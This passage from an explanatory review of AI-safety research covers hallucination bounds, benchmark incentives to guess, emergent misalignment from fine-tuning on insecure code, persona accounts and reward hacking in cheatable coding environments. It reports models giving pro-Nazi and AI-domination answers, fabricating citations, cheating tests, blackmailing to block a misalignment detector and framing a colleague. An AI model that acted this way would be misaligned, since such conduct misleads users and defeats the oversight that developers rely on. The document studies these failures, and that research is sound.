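The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. The first is accepting a false statement. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, and the judge accepts it only if the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its share of the test. The second is rejecting a true statement, which happens when the model generates it with probability 1/|E| or less. When δ is small, the model generates statements at or below this threshold about as often as they occur in real text. At most |V| of these statements are true, so the true ones make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output. The rest of its output at or below the threshold is false.

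Suppose the text consists of statements about the birthdays of 1,000 people, all mentioned equally often. Ignoring leap years, there are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The model was trained on the birthdays of 800 people and gives those true statements 80% of its probability. It spreads the other 20% evenly over the 73,000 possible statements about the remaining 200 people. Each of these 73,000 statements gets about 2.740 in a million, just under the threshold of 2.747 in a million, so the judge wrongly rejects the 200 that are true. Those 200 make up 20% of real text and 10% of the test. With δ at zero, the bound is 0.20 − 0.003, or about 19.7%, and the model writes falsehoods 19.9% of the time.

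This is a theoretical repair test. It removes the most obvious possible fault, errors in the training data, and the model still produces false output. Real corpora do contain errors, and models can add to the problem by copying them. The model gives some probability to the 200 people it has not seen because real text mentions them, and the loss heavily penalises ruling out something that then occurs. The result therefore supports the shared-origin explanation at the levels of the training signal and generalisation.

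### Facts that appear once

In the example, the right share of the model's output was about people who never appeared in its training data. The model could estimate that share with a method due to Alan Turing, which uses the share of training observations that occur exactly once. If the training data are 1,600 random statements about the 1,000 people, about 200 people never come up and about 320 come up once. The statements about those 320 people are 20% of the data, and the 200 unseen people also account for 20% of future text.

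Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to derive a minimum rate of false output, and the 2025 paper extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model (one that has only been pretrained) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once estimates how much the model has not seen. The model may have memorised those facts, so they are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

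The exact statement is that, with probability at least 99%,

rate of false output ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the once-seen share, m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, m is 364. With s at 20% and perfect calibration, a billion examples guarantee an error rate of at least 18.9%, but a million guarantee only 7.7%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method gets the rate down to roughly s, so no much higher minimum is possible.

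The theorem applies only to arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. Spelling follows patterns, so the theorem does not predict spelling errors. Capitals of countries are arbitrary, but they appear so often in the training data that s is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple models that predict each item in a list from the one before. They trained the models on 10,000 film facts and varied how often facts were repeated. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100%, false output rose from about 0 to about 50%, in the predicted direction. The rise was less than one-for-one, which is compatible with the theorem because miscalibration rose too.

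### Calibration and the option to abstain

The bound is informative only when δ is small. Pretraining tends to make it small, because δ equals the slope of the loss when the probabilities of all above-threshold statements are scaled up or down together. If the 800 known birthdays made up 80% of the text but the model gave them only 70% of its probability, scaling up their probabilities would reduce the loss, so gradient descent would do so.

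Later training can undo this calibration. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before RL and less so afterwards. Calibration on multiple-choice questions is a different measure from δ, but the finding fits Kalai and colleagues' view that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a calculator and a database of answers, and returned "I don't know" for everything else.

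In the birthday example, a model that said "I don't know" about the 200 unseen people would make no false statements. But δ would be 0.2, so the bound would no longer guarantee any errors. The model would also be worse at predicting the text, which states those people's birthdays. Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the corpus would not solve this, because they would show when the writers lacked an answer, not when the model lacks one.

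Miao and Kearns deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which made the models overconfident about the facts in them. False output fell by up to 40% without a loss of accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations tested. This is hard to reconcile with the view that false statements are a malfunction caused by poor training, since moving the models away from the best fit made them more truthful.

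The theorem doesn't explain some of the best-known hallucinations, however, such as invented court cases. Lawyers have been fined $5,000 for submitting legal research that cited them. Kalai and Vempala observe that publications usually appear many times in the training data, so there is no statistical need for a model to invent them. They suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. Model limitations can also cause errors unrelated to rare facts, such as miscounting letters. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly said that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, although it contains one. Models receive text in chunks, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. A related model that spelled the word out first got the answer right.

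### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess that is right with probability q earns q points on average, so any guess with a chance of being right beats abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer with factual errors.

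Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs L points. A guess is now worth q − L(1 − q), which is positive only if q is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, a guess that is right half the time is worth 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so the model should abstain. It should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

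OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article accompanying the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two columns below show what each model would score per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −56 |
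| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −201 |

o4-mini has a slightly higher standard score, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. With the penalty, it scores far lower than the other model, and a model that never answered would score higher than both.

This argument is weakest in its step from tests to training. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They affect training through developers, who choose data, methods and models that score well. Kalai and colleagues do not measure how much false output arises this way. The link is more direct when developers use the same right-or-wrong score as the reward in reinforcement learning, because training then strengthens successful guesses and never favours abstaining over guessing.

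Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for signs of such an incentive in invented references. He put 900 questions to open models at different stages of training, and the rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after later training. Asking for citations also increased fabrication much more in the later models. He had predicted that the increase would be concentrated on the questions where the incentive to fabricate should be strongest, but it wasn't. Naboulsi concludes that rewards are "possibly, but not proven" to be the cause, because models that had learned to follow instructions might also produce citations on request. Researchers would have to change the reward during training to settle the question.

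### Whether different grading reduces false statements

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple remedy on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. For GPT-5, wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, but correct answers also fell from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the remedy improved the score of all four models at every penalty they tried. These results are good evidence about which scoring rules would encourage developers to adopt a remedy, but the researchers did not retrain any model.

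Other researchers have changed the reward in training, with mixed results. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes RL on multiple-choice medical questions in which "I don't know" earned its own reward. As this reward increased, one small model's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, and it abstained on 41% of the questions. Another small model ended up abstaining on all of them. The method did not work on open-ended questions because the starting model so rarely said "I don't know" that RL had little to reinforce. The formula for the RL optimum predicts the same difficulty for any response that starts with a very low probability.

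The tendency to abstain on everything may be a general problem. *KARL* (2026) reports an "abstention collapse" when a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derive conditions for this collapse in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. If answering everything loses points on average, training first pushes the model towards abstaining. Once it almost always abstains, it produces too few answers to learn from the reward which questions to attempt. The pull back towards the starting model weakens at the same rate. The average reward still rises towards zero, so the model seems to be improving.

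If the model can answer some questions reliably, abstaining on everything is not the best policy under these scores. Unlike the flattery in the earlier worked example, this collapse therefore falls short of the optimum, but it doesn't require a bug either. Che and colleagues propose training the model to always give an answer and a confidence estimate, using a score that rewards accurate estimates. The developer can then withhold answers below a chosen confidence. Even without a collapse, the 75% threshold may not hold exactly in practice. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a model's uncertainty may not match its real chance of being correct.

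These experiments show that the training signal strongly affects how often a model guesses, though not that the original signal was faulty.

### Hallucination, confabulation and bullshit

The word "hallucination" matters here only because it suggests that false statements, unlike true ones, come from a disturbance. Kalai and colleagues keep the word but note that the behaviour differs fundamentally from human perceptual experience. OpenAI rejects the idea that hallucinations are a "mysterious glitch".

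"Confabulation" has a narrower technical meaning. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses it for answers that a model gives without enough knowledge and that are arbitrary or change between attempts. The term covers DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays but not a common myth that a model has learned from its corpus and repeats every time, and these two kinds of falsehood may have different causes.

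"Bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, is speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Calling a language model's output bullshit implies that its true and false statements come from the same process. Pretraining partly fits this description, since its loss measures how well the model predicts text and has no separate term for truth. In the birthday example, the same set of probabilities produces both the correct dates and the invented ones. But the model gives each known date a far higher probability than any of its guesses, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that activity inside real models can help predict whether an answer is correct. True and false statements can therefore share a training process even if the model handles them differently when it answers. The theorem can't show whether the model does so because, like the formula for the RL optimum, it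 concerns only probabilities.

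## Experiments that fine-tune models on narrow data

Outsiders rarely know exactly what a company's training rewarded, so a misbehaving product is poor evidence about what causes misbehaviour. Researchers who fine-tune a model can choose every training example and repeat the training with one thing changed. In 2025, Owain Evans and his colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it also gave hostile answers on subjects unrelated to code.

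### The insecure-code experiment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help. Each user asked for ordinary code, and each answer contained a security vulnerability with no comment or explanation. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new coding tasks, while the original GPT-4o rarely did.

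The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer for harm from 0 to 100, and a similar check removed incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology or gave illegal advice. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

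The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Under the test of company, we would expect this if misaligned and desired behaviour share an origin, but the models differ in many ways besides ability. Evans told Qureshi (2026) that the effect of model strength is not well understood.

These rates apply to a few selected questions, not to everyday conversations. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) objects that eight questions per model give little statistical power. However, the basic effect has also appeared with other data. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to the same eight questions were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on sound advice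 in the same fields.

### What the controls rule out

Betley and colleagues tested whether the same insecure code would cause broad misalignment if the user had explicitly asked for vulnerabilities, for example to teach a class. The model trained on these rewritten requests did not become broadly misaligned, which suggests that bad data does not simply damage the model. A model trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned either, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the change.

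Betley and colleagues suggest that the results differed because of the assistant's apparent intent. It seems to be helping when it gives a teacher the flawed program she asked for, but it seems to be committing sabotage when it secretly adds the same flaw to a customer's program.

The comparison could still fit the view that bad data damages models, because the teaching version may have caused less damage by changing the model less. Training changes a model less when the model already gives the target text a high probability. With a loss of −log p, where p is that probability, the push towards the target text is proportional to 1 − p. If a model would write a flawed line 90% of the time when asked and 5% of the time otherwise, 1 − p is 0.10 in the teaching version and 0.95 in the original.

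Another control makes general damage from fine-tuning a less convincing explanation. Betley and colleagues also compared their insecure-code models with models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, a substantial change for a model that normally refuses them. Those models complied but did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models typically still refused openly harmful requests but gave malicious answers to innocent questions. General damage would not produce such different patterns.

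A more specific version of the damage idea is that fine-tuning wears away a model's safety training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) states in its subtitle that narrow fine-tuning "erodes safety alignment". But narrow fine-tuning also causes broad misalignment in models with little or no safety training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. This version started with a misalignment score of 7%, because of a few narrow problems such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. After fine-tuning on incorrect answers, it became about as broadly misaligned as the safety-trained version did.

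Betley and colleagues found broader misconduct even in a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, after training it on insecure code. The model answered everything in code, so they had to place their questions inside a programming task. They advise caution about the exact rate of misconduct because a line of code that displays "join my cult" could count either as insecure code or as broader misconduct.

Later work has weakened the teaching control but not overturned it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching examples, then added a note about preparing class materials to the usual questions. Misaligned answers rose from almost none to 7.1%. The note had almost no effect on a model trained on secure code, and GPT-4o trained on the teaching examples reached only 0.3%. General damage to the model should not depend on whether a prompt mentions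 a class. But GPT-4.1 also made sexist remarks, which apparent intent doesn't fully explain, because helping a teacher gives an assistant no reason to make them.

### Why the broad solution wins

The model could have learned to write insecure code without changing its other behaviour. In a survey registered before the results were known, experts failed to predict that its other behaviour would change. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) investigates why training favours this broad change over the narrow one.

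They first showed that models can learn a narrow one. They added a KL penalty like the one developers use in RL. In outline, the model then minimises

loss on the harmful examples + λ × (KL divergence from the original model)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the misbehaviour to stay narrow, the penalty has to discourage changes to answers outside the harmful subject. With it, the models learned the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned, so the networks are able to keep the two apart.

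Soligo and colleagues then compared the two solutions. The broad one reached a lower loss, so gradient descent favours it when there is no penalty. Small perturbations also degraded it less. This probably matters in training, because each step uses only a few examples and so moves the parameters in a slightly random direction. The broad solution also had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text. That suggests a general distinction between good and bad conduct was already useful for predicting text in pretraining, much more so than a distinction between bad advice on one subject and good advice on everything else.

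None of this involves a fault in the update rule. In CoinRun, two goals fitted the training data equally well, and the agent learned the one its designers did not want. In this experiment, the unwanted solution fits slightly better than the wanted one and is more stable. The experiment therefore supports the shared-origin explanation at the level of generalisation, even though the researchers chose harmful examples.

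In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that the better Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 models fitted their narrow training data, the more harmful their answers generally were elsewhere. Changing how the learning rate varied during training did not produce a model that fitted the data equally well and was much less harmful, though Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their search may have missed one.

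Stopping training early might still keep the misbehaviour from spreading, but Betley and colleagues doubted that this would work. When they trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on secure and insecure code, the two versions differed in coding before they differed in alignment, at around step 40, but coding performance kept improving after that. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports more encouraging results. In its main example, a model became misaligned after 40 steps of insecure-code training, but stopping at step 8 preserved both its task performance and its alignment. In other cases, developers would have to stop at 75–87% of full task performance. In both papers, models learned the narrow skill before they became misaligned, and the papers disagree only about whether the gap is large enough to be useful.

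### The persona account

Soligo and colleagues' measurements don't explain why a broadly bad solution should fit better. Evans offered an explanation in his interview with Qureshi. He said that a language model learns during pretraining to write in the voices of many characters, including the helpful assistant. When the assistant in the training examples sabotages a user's code, fine-tuning changes the character that the model gives the assistant. The pretraining text rarely if ever describes someone who sabotages code but is kind and honest about everything else, while generally malicious characters are more common in it. A stable character that shapes a model's answers across topics is called a persona.

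A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose the model starts with three possible characters for the assistant, and gives 98.9% probability to a helpful one, 1% to one that is malicious everywhere, and 0.1% to one that is malicious only in conversations that look like programming. The helpful character writes insecure code 5% of the time, and the other two each write it 90% of the time.

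After three insecure answers, we multiply each assistant's starting probability by the chance that it would give those answers, then rescale the results so that they sum to one. The assistant that is malicious everywhere now has a probability of about 90%, the one that is malicious only around code has 9%, and the helpful one has less than 2%. Further insecure code can't change the ten-to-one ratio between the two malicious assistants, because both are equally likely to write it.

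The same calculation accounts for the teaching control. If the user asks for insecure code, the helpful assistant supplies it as readily as the other characters do, so the examples don't make any character more likely. Real training adjusts parameters without explicitly calculating these probabilities. Evans says he does not have a full explanation, since neural networks can also memorise very specific habits.

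One experiment provided evidence for the persona account without any bad behaviour in the training data. Researchers trained a model on 90 answers they had written to match Adolf Hitler's biography, on subjects such as favourite composers and soups but not politics. Individual answers, such as liking Wagner, fit many people, but the full set fits only Hitler. The trained model gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views. The team got a similar effect with US presidents, including early ones who appear much less often in the pretraining text.

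The Hitler answers used an unusual format, and the researchers mixed them with 3,000 ordinary examples. In tests by Dubiński and colleagues, a model trained on this mix called itself Hitler in 31% of its answers when the question asked for that format. The model behaved normally when the question didn't ask for it. A filter that checks each example separately would find nothing to remove, so this result is difficult to attribute to corrupted data.

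Some models describe the change in their written reasoning. In OpenAI's version of the insecure-code experiment, one model wrote that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona". This is weaker evidence, because the reasoning a model writes before an answer may not accurately describe what caused the answer.

### Rival explanations

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the misbehaviour spreads to prompts that resemble the training data, and they reject the persona account. They collected 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way. Before any harmful training, they ran the models on these prompts and measured how far their internal activity was from its average on the training prompts. They then trained the models and scored how evil their answers were.

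Across 12 combinations of models and data, closer prompts tended to get more evil answers. The average rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, compared with −0.07 for models that had not been fine-tuned. Li and colleagues report results from the layer of each network where the relationship was strongest, which somewhat exaggerates it, but many other layers showed the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues also found that activity before fine-tuning predicted how aligned the answers would be afterwards, although it accounted for only 22–52% of the variation.

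The form of the training data mattered as well as its content. Li and colleagues took examples in which the assistant gives bad medical advice or admits to unpopular tastes, such as out-of-tune recorder solos, and rewrote them as programming tasks. They also turned insecure code into requests for advice. Training on the code version of the same content produced on average 52.5% less misalignment. Li and colleagues also dispute Soligo and colleagues' finding that different harmful data sets lead to the same internal representation of misalignment.

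Their main argument against personas is that a model told to play an evil character behaves badly however far the prompt is from the training data, whereas a fine-tuned model's bad behaviour depends on that distance. Fine-tuning therefore can't have switched the model completely to an evil character. This is evidence against the simplest version of the persona account, but a model could also learn a character that appears only in certain contexts. Distance can help predict where the misbehaviour will spread, but it doesn't explain why training on insecure code should produce praise for Nazis.

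Another rival explanation relies on the geometry of the network. A model can represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. If two directions of length one have a cosine similarity of 0.3, moving the model's activations one unit along the first also moves them 0.3 units along the second. According to a summary by Vetter and colleagues, Minegishi and colleagues proposed in 2026 that training data are most likely to cause emergent misalignment when their features lie close to toxic ones. Strengthening the features for insecure code would then also strengthen the toxic features, without any change in the model's character.

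The persona and superposition accounts may be compatible. Pretraining could have placed these features close together because the same sort of character displays them. If harmful training also strengthened nearby features that were unrelated in meaning, that would favour superposition, since no persona would connect them. Under either account, ordinary training produces the overlap, so evidence for superposition would not support the malfunction explanation.

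Evans's own work on subliminal learning is the hardest evidence for the persona account to explain. His team gave a model a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed numbers associated with owls. A second model trained on the remaining sequences also came to prefer owls, especially if both models came from the same base model. Similar effects occur in tiny neural networks, which have no personas to adopt.

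This makes another of Betley and colleagues' experiments harder to interpret. They instructed GPT-4o to be evil and misaligned, had it continue lists of numbers, and then trained GPT-4o on the results without showing it the instruction. The trained model became misaligned, particularly when the test questions had the same format as the training data. The lists often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, which might suggest an evil character. But because GPT-4o also wrote the numbers, it could also have passed on the trait through patterns that have no meaning to a reader. GPT-4o stayed aligned when trained on numbers written under a helpful instruction, but that would be expected under either explanation.

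### Where the tendencies come from

The persona account implies that changing the pretraining text should change how the assistant behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the third, they added artificial documents about AI systems making bad choices in high-stakes situations, and for the fourth, documents about AI systems making good ones. These documents made up about 1% of each model's training text.

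They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions and asked what an AI assistant would do. In one scenario, the assistant could build a successor that follows its developers' goals or one that secretly keeps the assistant's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first column of results below, but not those in the second column.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, situations not covered |
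|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the clearest effect, and it carried over to the new situations. The effect of the bad examples is harder to interpret. Misaligned choices rose from 45% to 51%, but a model that picked at random would make them 50% of the time, so the model may have moved closer to guessing. The rise also did not carry over. Removing the discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices but did not eliminate them, so the discussion can account for only part of the tendency.

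All four models then received the same later training, which included safety examples. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with the added good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model with the added bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, which does not fit a simple rule that models become what they read about. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training.

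Vetter and colleagues worked backwards from misbehaviour to text. They identified internal features that made models misbehave, then searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most strongly. Stories about villains and domination came up repeatedly. The models' developers had not disclosed their pretraining data, so the researchers used an open collection as a substitute.

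But fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make a model misaligned. Fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did, even in models other than the one whose features were used to find the documents. The persona account can explain this difference. A model trained on a story about a villain learns what villains are like, but it only learns that the assistant is a villain if it is trained on villainous answers to questions. Vetter and colleagues can't rule out that machine-written text simply has some property that makes the effect stronger.

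Nearly all the data sets known to cause emergent misalignment are at least partly machine-written. Betley and colleagues mention one study in which incorrect answers written by people also caused broad misalignment, but the affected models tended to become incoherent too. Without better evidence from human-written data, it is unclear how often ordinary training would cause the effect by accident.

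### Training on narrow good examples

Evans told Qureshi that he expects narrow good examples to make a misaligned model behave better on other subjects too. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. They first trained it to follow instructions without teaching it to refuse anything, and over 90% of its responses in a safety test were unsafe.

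One experiment fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B using four constitutions, or lists of principles for an assistant. Three came from ethical traditions: consequentialism, which judges actions by their results; deontology, which is based on duties and rules; and virtue ethics, which concerns good character. The fourth described an assistant subordinate to humans. For each constitution, another model criticised unsafe answers and rewrote them to follow its principles. Each version of Mistral-7B was then fine-tuned on 500 examples of ordinary helpfulness and 500 of these safer answers.

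The researchers trained four versions with safety examples on many subjects, and the other eight with safety examples on only harassment or only illegal acts. They removed harassment examples that also involved weapons, and examples of illegal acts that also involved misinformation, to test the models on subjects missing from the training data.

All eight narrow versions became much safer, both on the general test and on the missing subjects. The version trained on harassment with the subordinate constitution improved least, but its rate of harmful responses was still about 56 percentage points lower than the starting model's. Roughly a third of its responses remained harmful, and the narrow versions were generally less safe than those trained on many subjects.

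This gain in safety is closer to the opposite of training a model to comply with harmful requests than to the opposite of the emergent misalignment in the insecure-code experiment. The safety test consisted of requests for harmful help, so a model could do well by learning to refuse anything that sounds dangerous. Betley and colleagues had found that complying with such requests and being malicious towards innocent users are separate behaviours.

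Del Pinal and colleagues also tested for personas by checking whether the models would endorse 360 statements about ethics and authority. They scored each constitution from 2 to 8, with more points if its models favoured its outlook over the other three and did so more strongly than models trained on the other constitutions. The narrow versions scored 8 for virtue ethics, 8 for deontology, 7 for consequentialism and 5 for subordination. Consequentialist examples made the model more consequentialist and less deontological, which there would be no reason to expect if training had produced only a generally good assistant.

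Some of these scores are less impressive than they look, partly because the starting model already tended to agree with virtue ethics. The rewritten answers may also have included phrases typical of each tradition, and the model could have recognised this vocabulary without acquiring a character that would guide its actions. This could happen even if the training examples never stated the principles, because words such as "duty" and "consequences" are enough to identify them.

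An experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters and little earlier safety training can show that good behaviour can spread from a narrow set of examples, but not how large the effect would be in a leading model that has already had extensive safety training. In Evans's view, a generally good character would also not be enough for developers. They want a very particular kind of good behaviour and extreme reliability, and almost any departure from it counts as misalignment.

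### Misbehaviour that returns after repair

Dubiński and colleagues found that three methods that seem to repair emergent misalignment can hide the misbehaviour without removing it. The methods are mixing the harmful examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that presents the bad behaviour as permitted in that context.

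In one test of mixing harmful and harmless data, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip. Such a model might suggest freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but it may suggest stealing cargo from ships if the question mentions the maritime industry.

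Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations gave a similar result. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The researchers then added a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation, telling the model to write its answer as text inside a Python program. Misalignment rose to 25%, and it was 22% even when insecure code made up only a fifth of the data.

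The earlier calculation with three characters shows why this might happen. Suppose that after the three insecure answers, the model sees ten good answers on other subjects. The assistant that is malicious everywhere would give each good answer half the time, while the other two would give it 99% of the time. The probability of the assistant that is malicious everywhere falls from 90% to less than 1%, but that of the assistant that is malicious only around code rises from 9% to 85%. The helpful assistant reaches only 14%, because it was unlikely to give the insecure answers. The good answers mainly teach the model not to misbehave on the subjects they cover.

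Training on good examples afterwards worked better. After 10,000 of them, GPT-4o's misalignment was close to zero on the standard questions and only 0.41% with the Python instruction, although the original model never gave misaligned answers with that instruction.

Inoculation prompting had less predictable results. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler experiment with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" in every training example. In nine of ten runs, this suppressed the claim to be Hitler when the instruction was absent. When it was present, those nine models claimed to be Hitler almost every time, compared with 31% for models trained without it. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes triggered the claim. A different inoculation instruction worked much better, and only very similar wording made the behaviour return.

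Developers who use inoculation prompting in RL train the model on answers it wrote itself. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by training GPT-4.1 on its own deliberate lies. When they repeated the instruction from training, the model gave misaligned answers 12% of the time, compared with 22% when another model had written the lies. Instructions similar or opposite to that one no longer had any effect. The same approach did not reliably help a smaller model, Qwen3-32B.

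An apparent fix for misalignment can also depend on an irrelevant detail of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but the researchers found that a difference in length between the good and bad examples largely explained the rapid recovery. When the lengths matched, they could repeatedly make the model misaligned and then aligned again. The paper concludes that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied.

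These findings make the test of repair harder to apply. A developer who removed a suspected fault, continued training and saw normal answers might conclude that the fault had caused the misbehaviour and that the repair had worked. But the misbehaviour could still appear when a prompt closely resembles the original training data. Even a comparison of models trained with and without the suspected fault should therefore include prompts that resemble the suspect examples.

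## Experiments with rewards that can be cheated

In the fine-tuning experiments, the model copied bad answers that researchers had chosen, whereas in RL developers supply only a score and the model discovers how to earn it. If the score has loopholes, training can teach the model to score well without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors and tried to subvert oversight. Anthropic's training environments are private, so Jose and Stastny (2026) built a public one and repeated the experiment in *Shallow Beliefs*.

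### Problems that reward only cheating

Jose and Stastny made the tests for 103 programming problems incorrect, so an honest solution would generally fail, but certain shortcuts made the checker report a pass. In the prompt, they told the model, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, that such shortcuts might exist and described them. They trained the model for only 24 steps. At each step it wrote several answers to each of about four problems, and the update made it more likely to produce the answers that scored above the average for their problem.

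The researchers used this prompt unchanged in some runs, and in others they added an instruction that presented cheating as acceptable. As a control, they trained models in a version of the environment with the loopholes closed. They ran each condition five times because random numbers alone can change the result of a run.

They then measured misalignment with three tests. In the first, an automated auditor put the model through 101 scenarios, and a judge scored the conversations on eight dimensions, such as deceiving the user unprompted or helping with harmful requests. The second test told the model that its company was about to install a system for detecting misaligned AI, and gave it information it could use as blackmail to stop the installation. In the third, the model worked as a trading assistant whose role would grow if one more human colleague were found breaking the rules, and it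 could invent a violation. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, served as auditor and judge throughout.

The overall score averages ten numbers: the scores on the eight dimensions and the rates of misconduct in the two other scenarios. It is therefore not the share of answers that were misaligned. Without the blackmail scenario, Llama scored 0.265 before any RL, presumably in part because the eight dimensions include anything the judge found disappointing or worth attention. Several dimensions also overlap, so one bad conversation can raise the average through more than one of them.

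### What changed when the models learned to cheat

By the end of training, the runs that learned to cheat did so almost every time. Misalignment rose in these runs as the cheating began, but did not rise in runs that never learned to cheat. Models trained with the loopholes closed were also less misaligned than models trained with them open.

The rise was small, however. Without the blackmail scenario, the average score went from 0.265 to 0.298. With it, the five cheating runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Jose and Stastny report that the original model's blackmail rate was close to zero, which would put its score with the scenario included at about 0.24.

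The runs that never cheated are also a weaker comparison than they seem. If honest answers fail the incorrect tests, a model that doesn't cheat gets almost no reward. Its answers all get the same score, so r − r̄ is zero and the update hardly changes the model. Comparing against these runs therefore can't separate the effect of learning to cheat from the effect of substantial RL of any kind. The closed-loophole control would have the same problem if its tests were still incorrect.

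Closing the loopholes is a version of the repair test, and it makes the wider misbehaviour disappear, as the malfunction explanation predicts. But a loophole counts as a fault only if the checker differs from what its programmers meant to write, not if the tests they chose cover too little. Jose and Stastny created their loopholes deliberately, so their experiment can't show which description fits a real company's training environment.

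The runs with the added instruction are more informative because the models still used the loopholes, but most of the wider misbehaviour did not appear. A loophole can explain why a model cheats at programming, but on this evidence it isn't enough to explain why the model would also frame a colleague.

### The same reward with a different instruction

Jose and Stastny tried two versions of the added instruction. In one, they told the model that its only goal was to satisfy the grading script. In the other, they asked it to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would help the developers understand their environments. Models trained with these instructions had misalignment scores very close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. This technique, called inoculation prompting, worked here without any change to the algorithm or the scoring.

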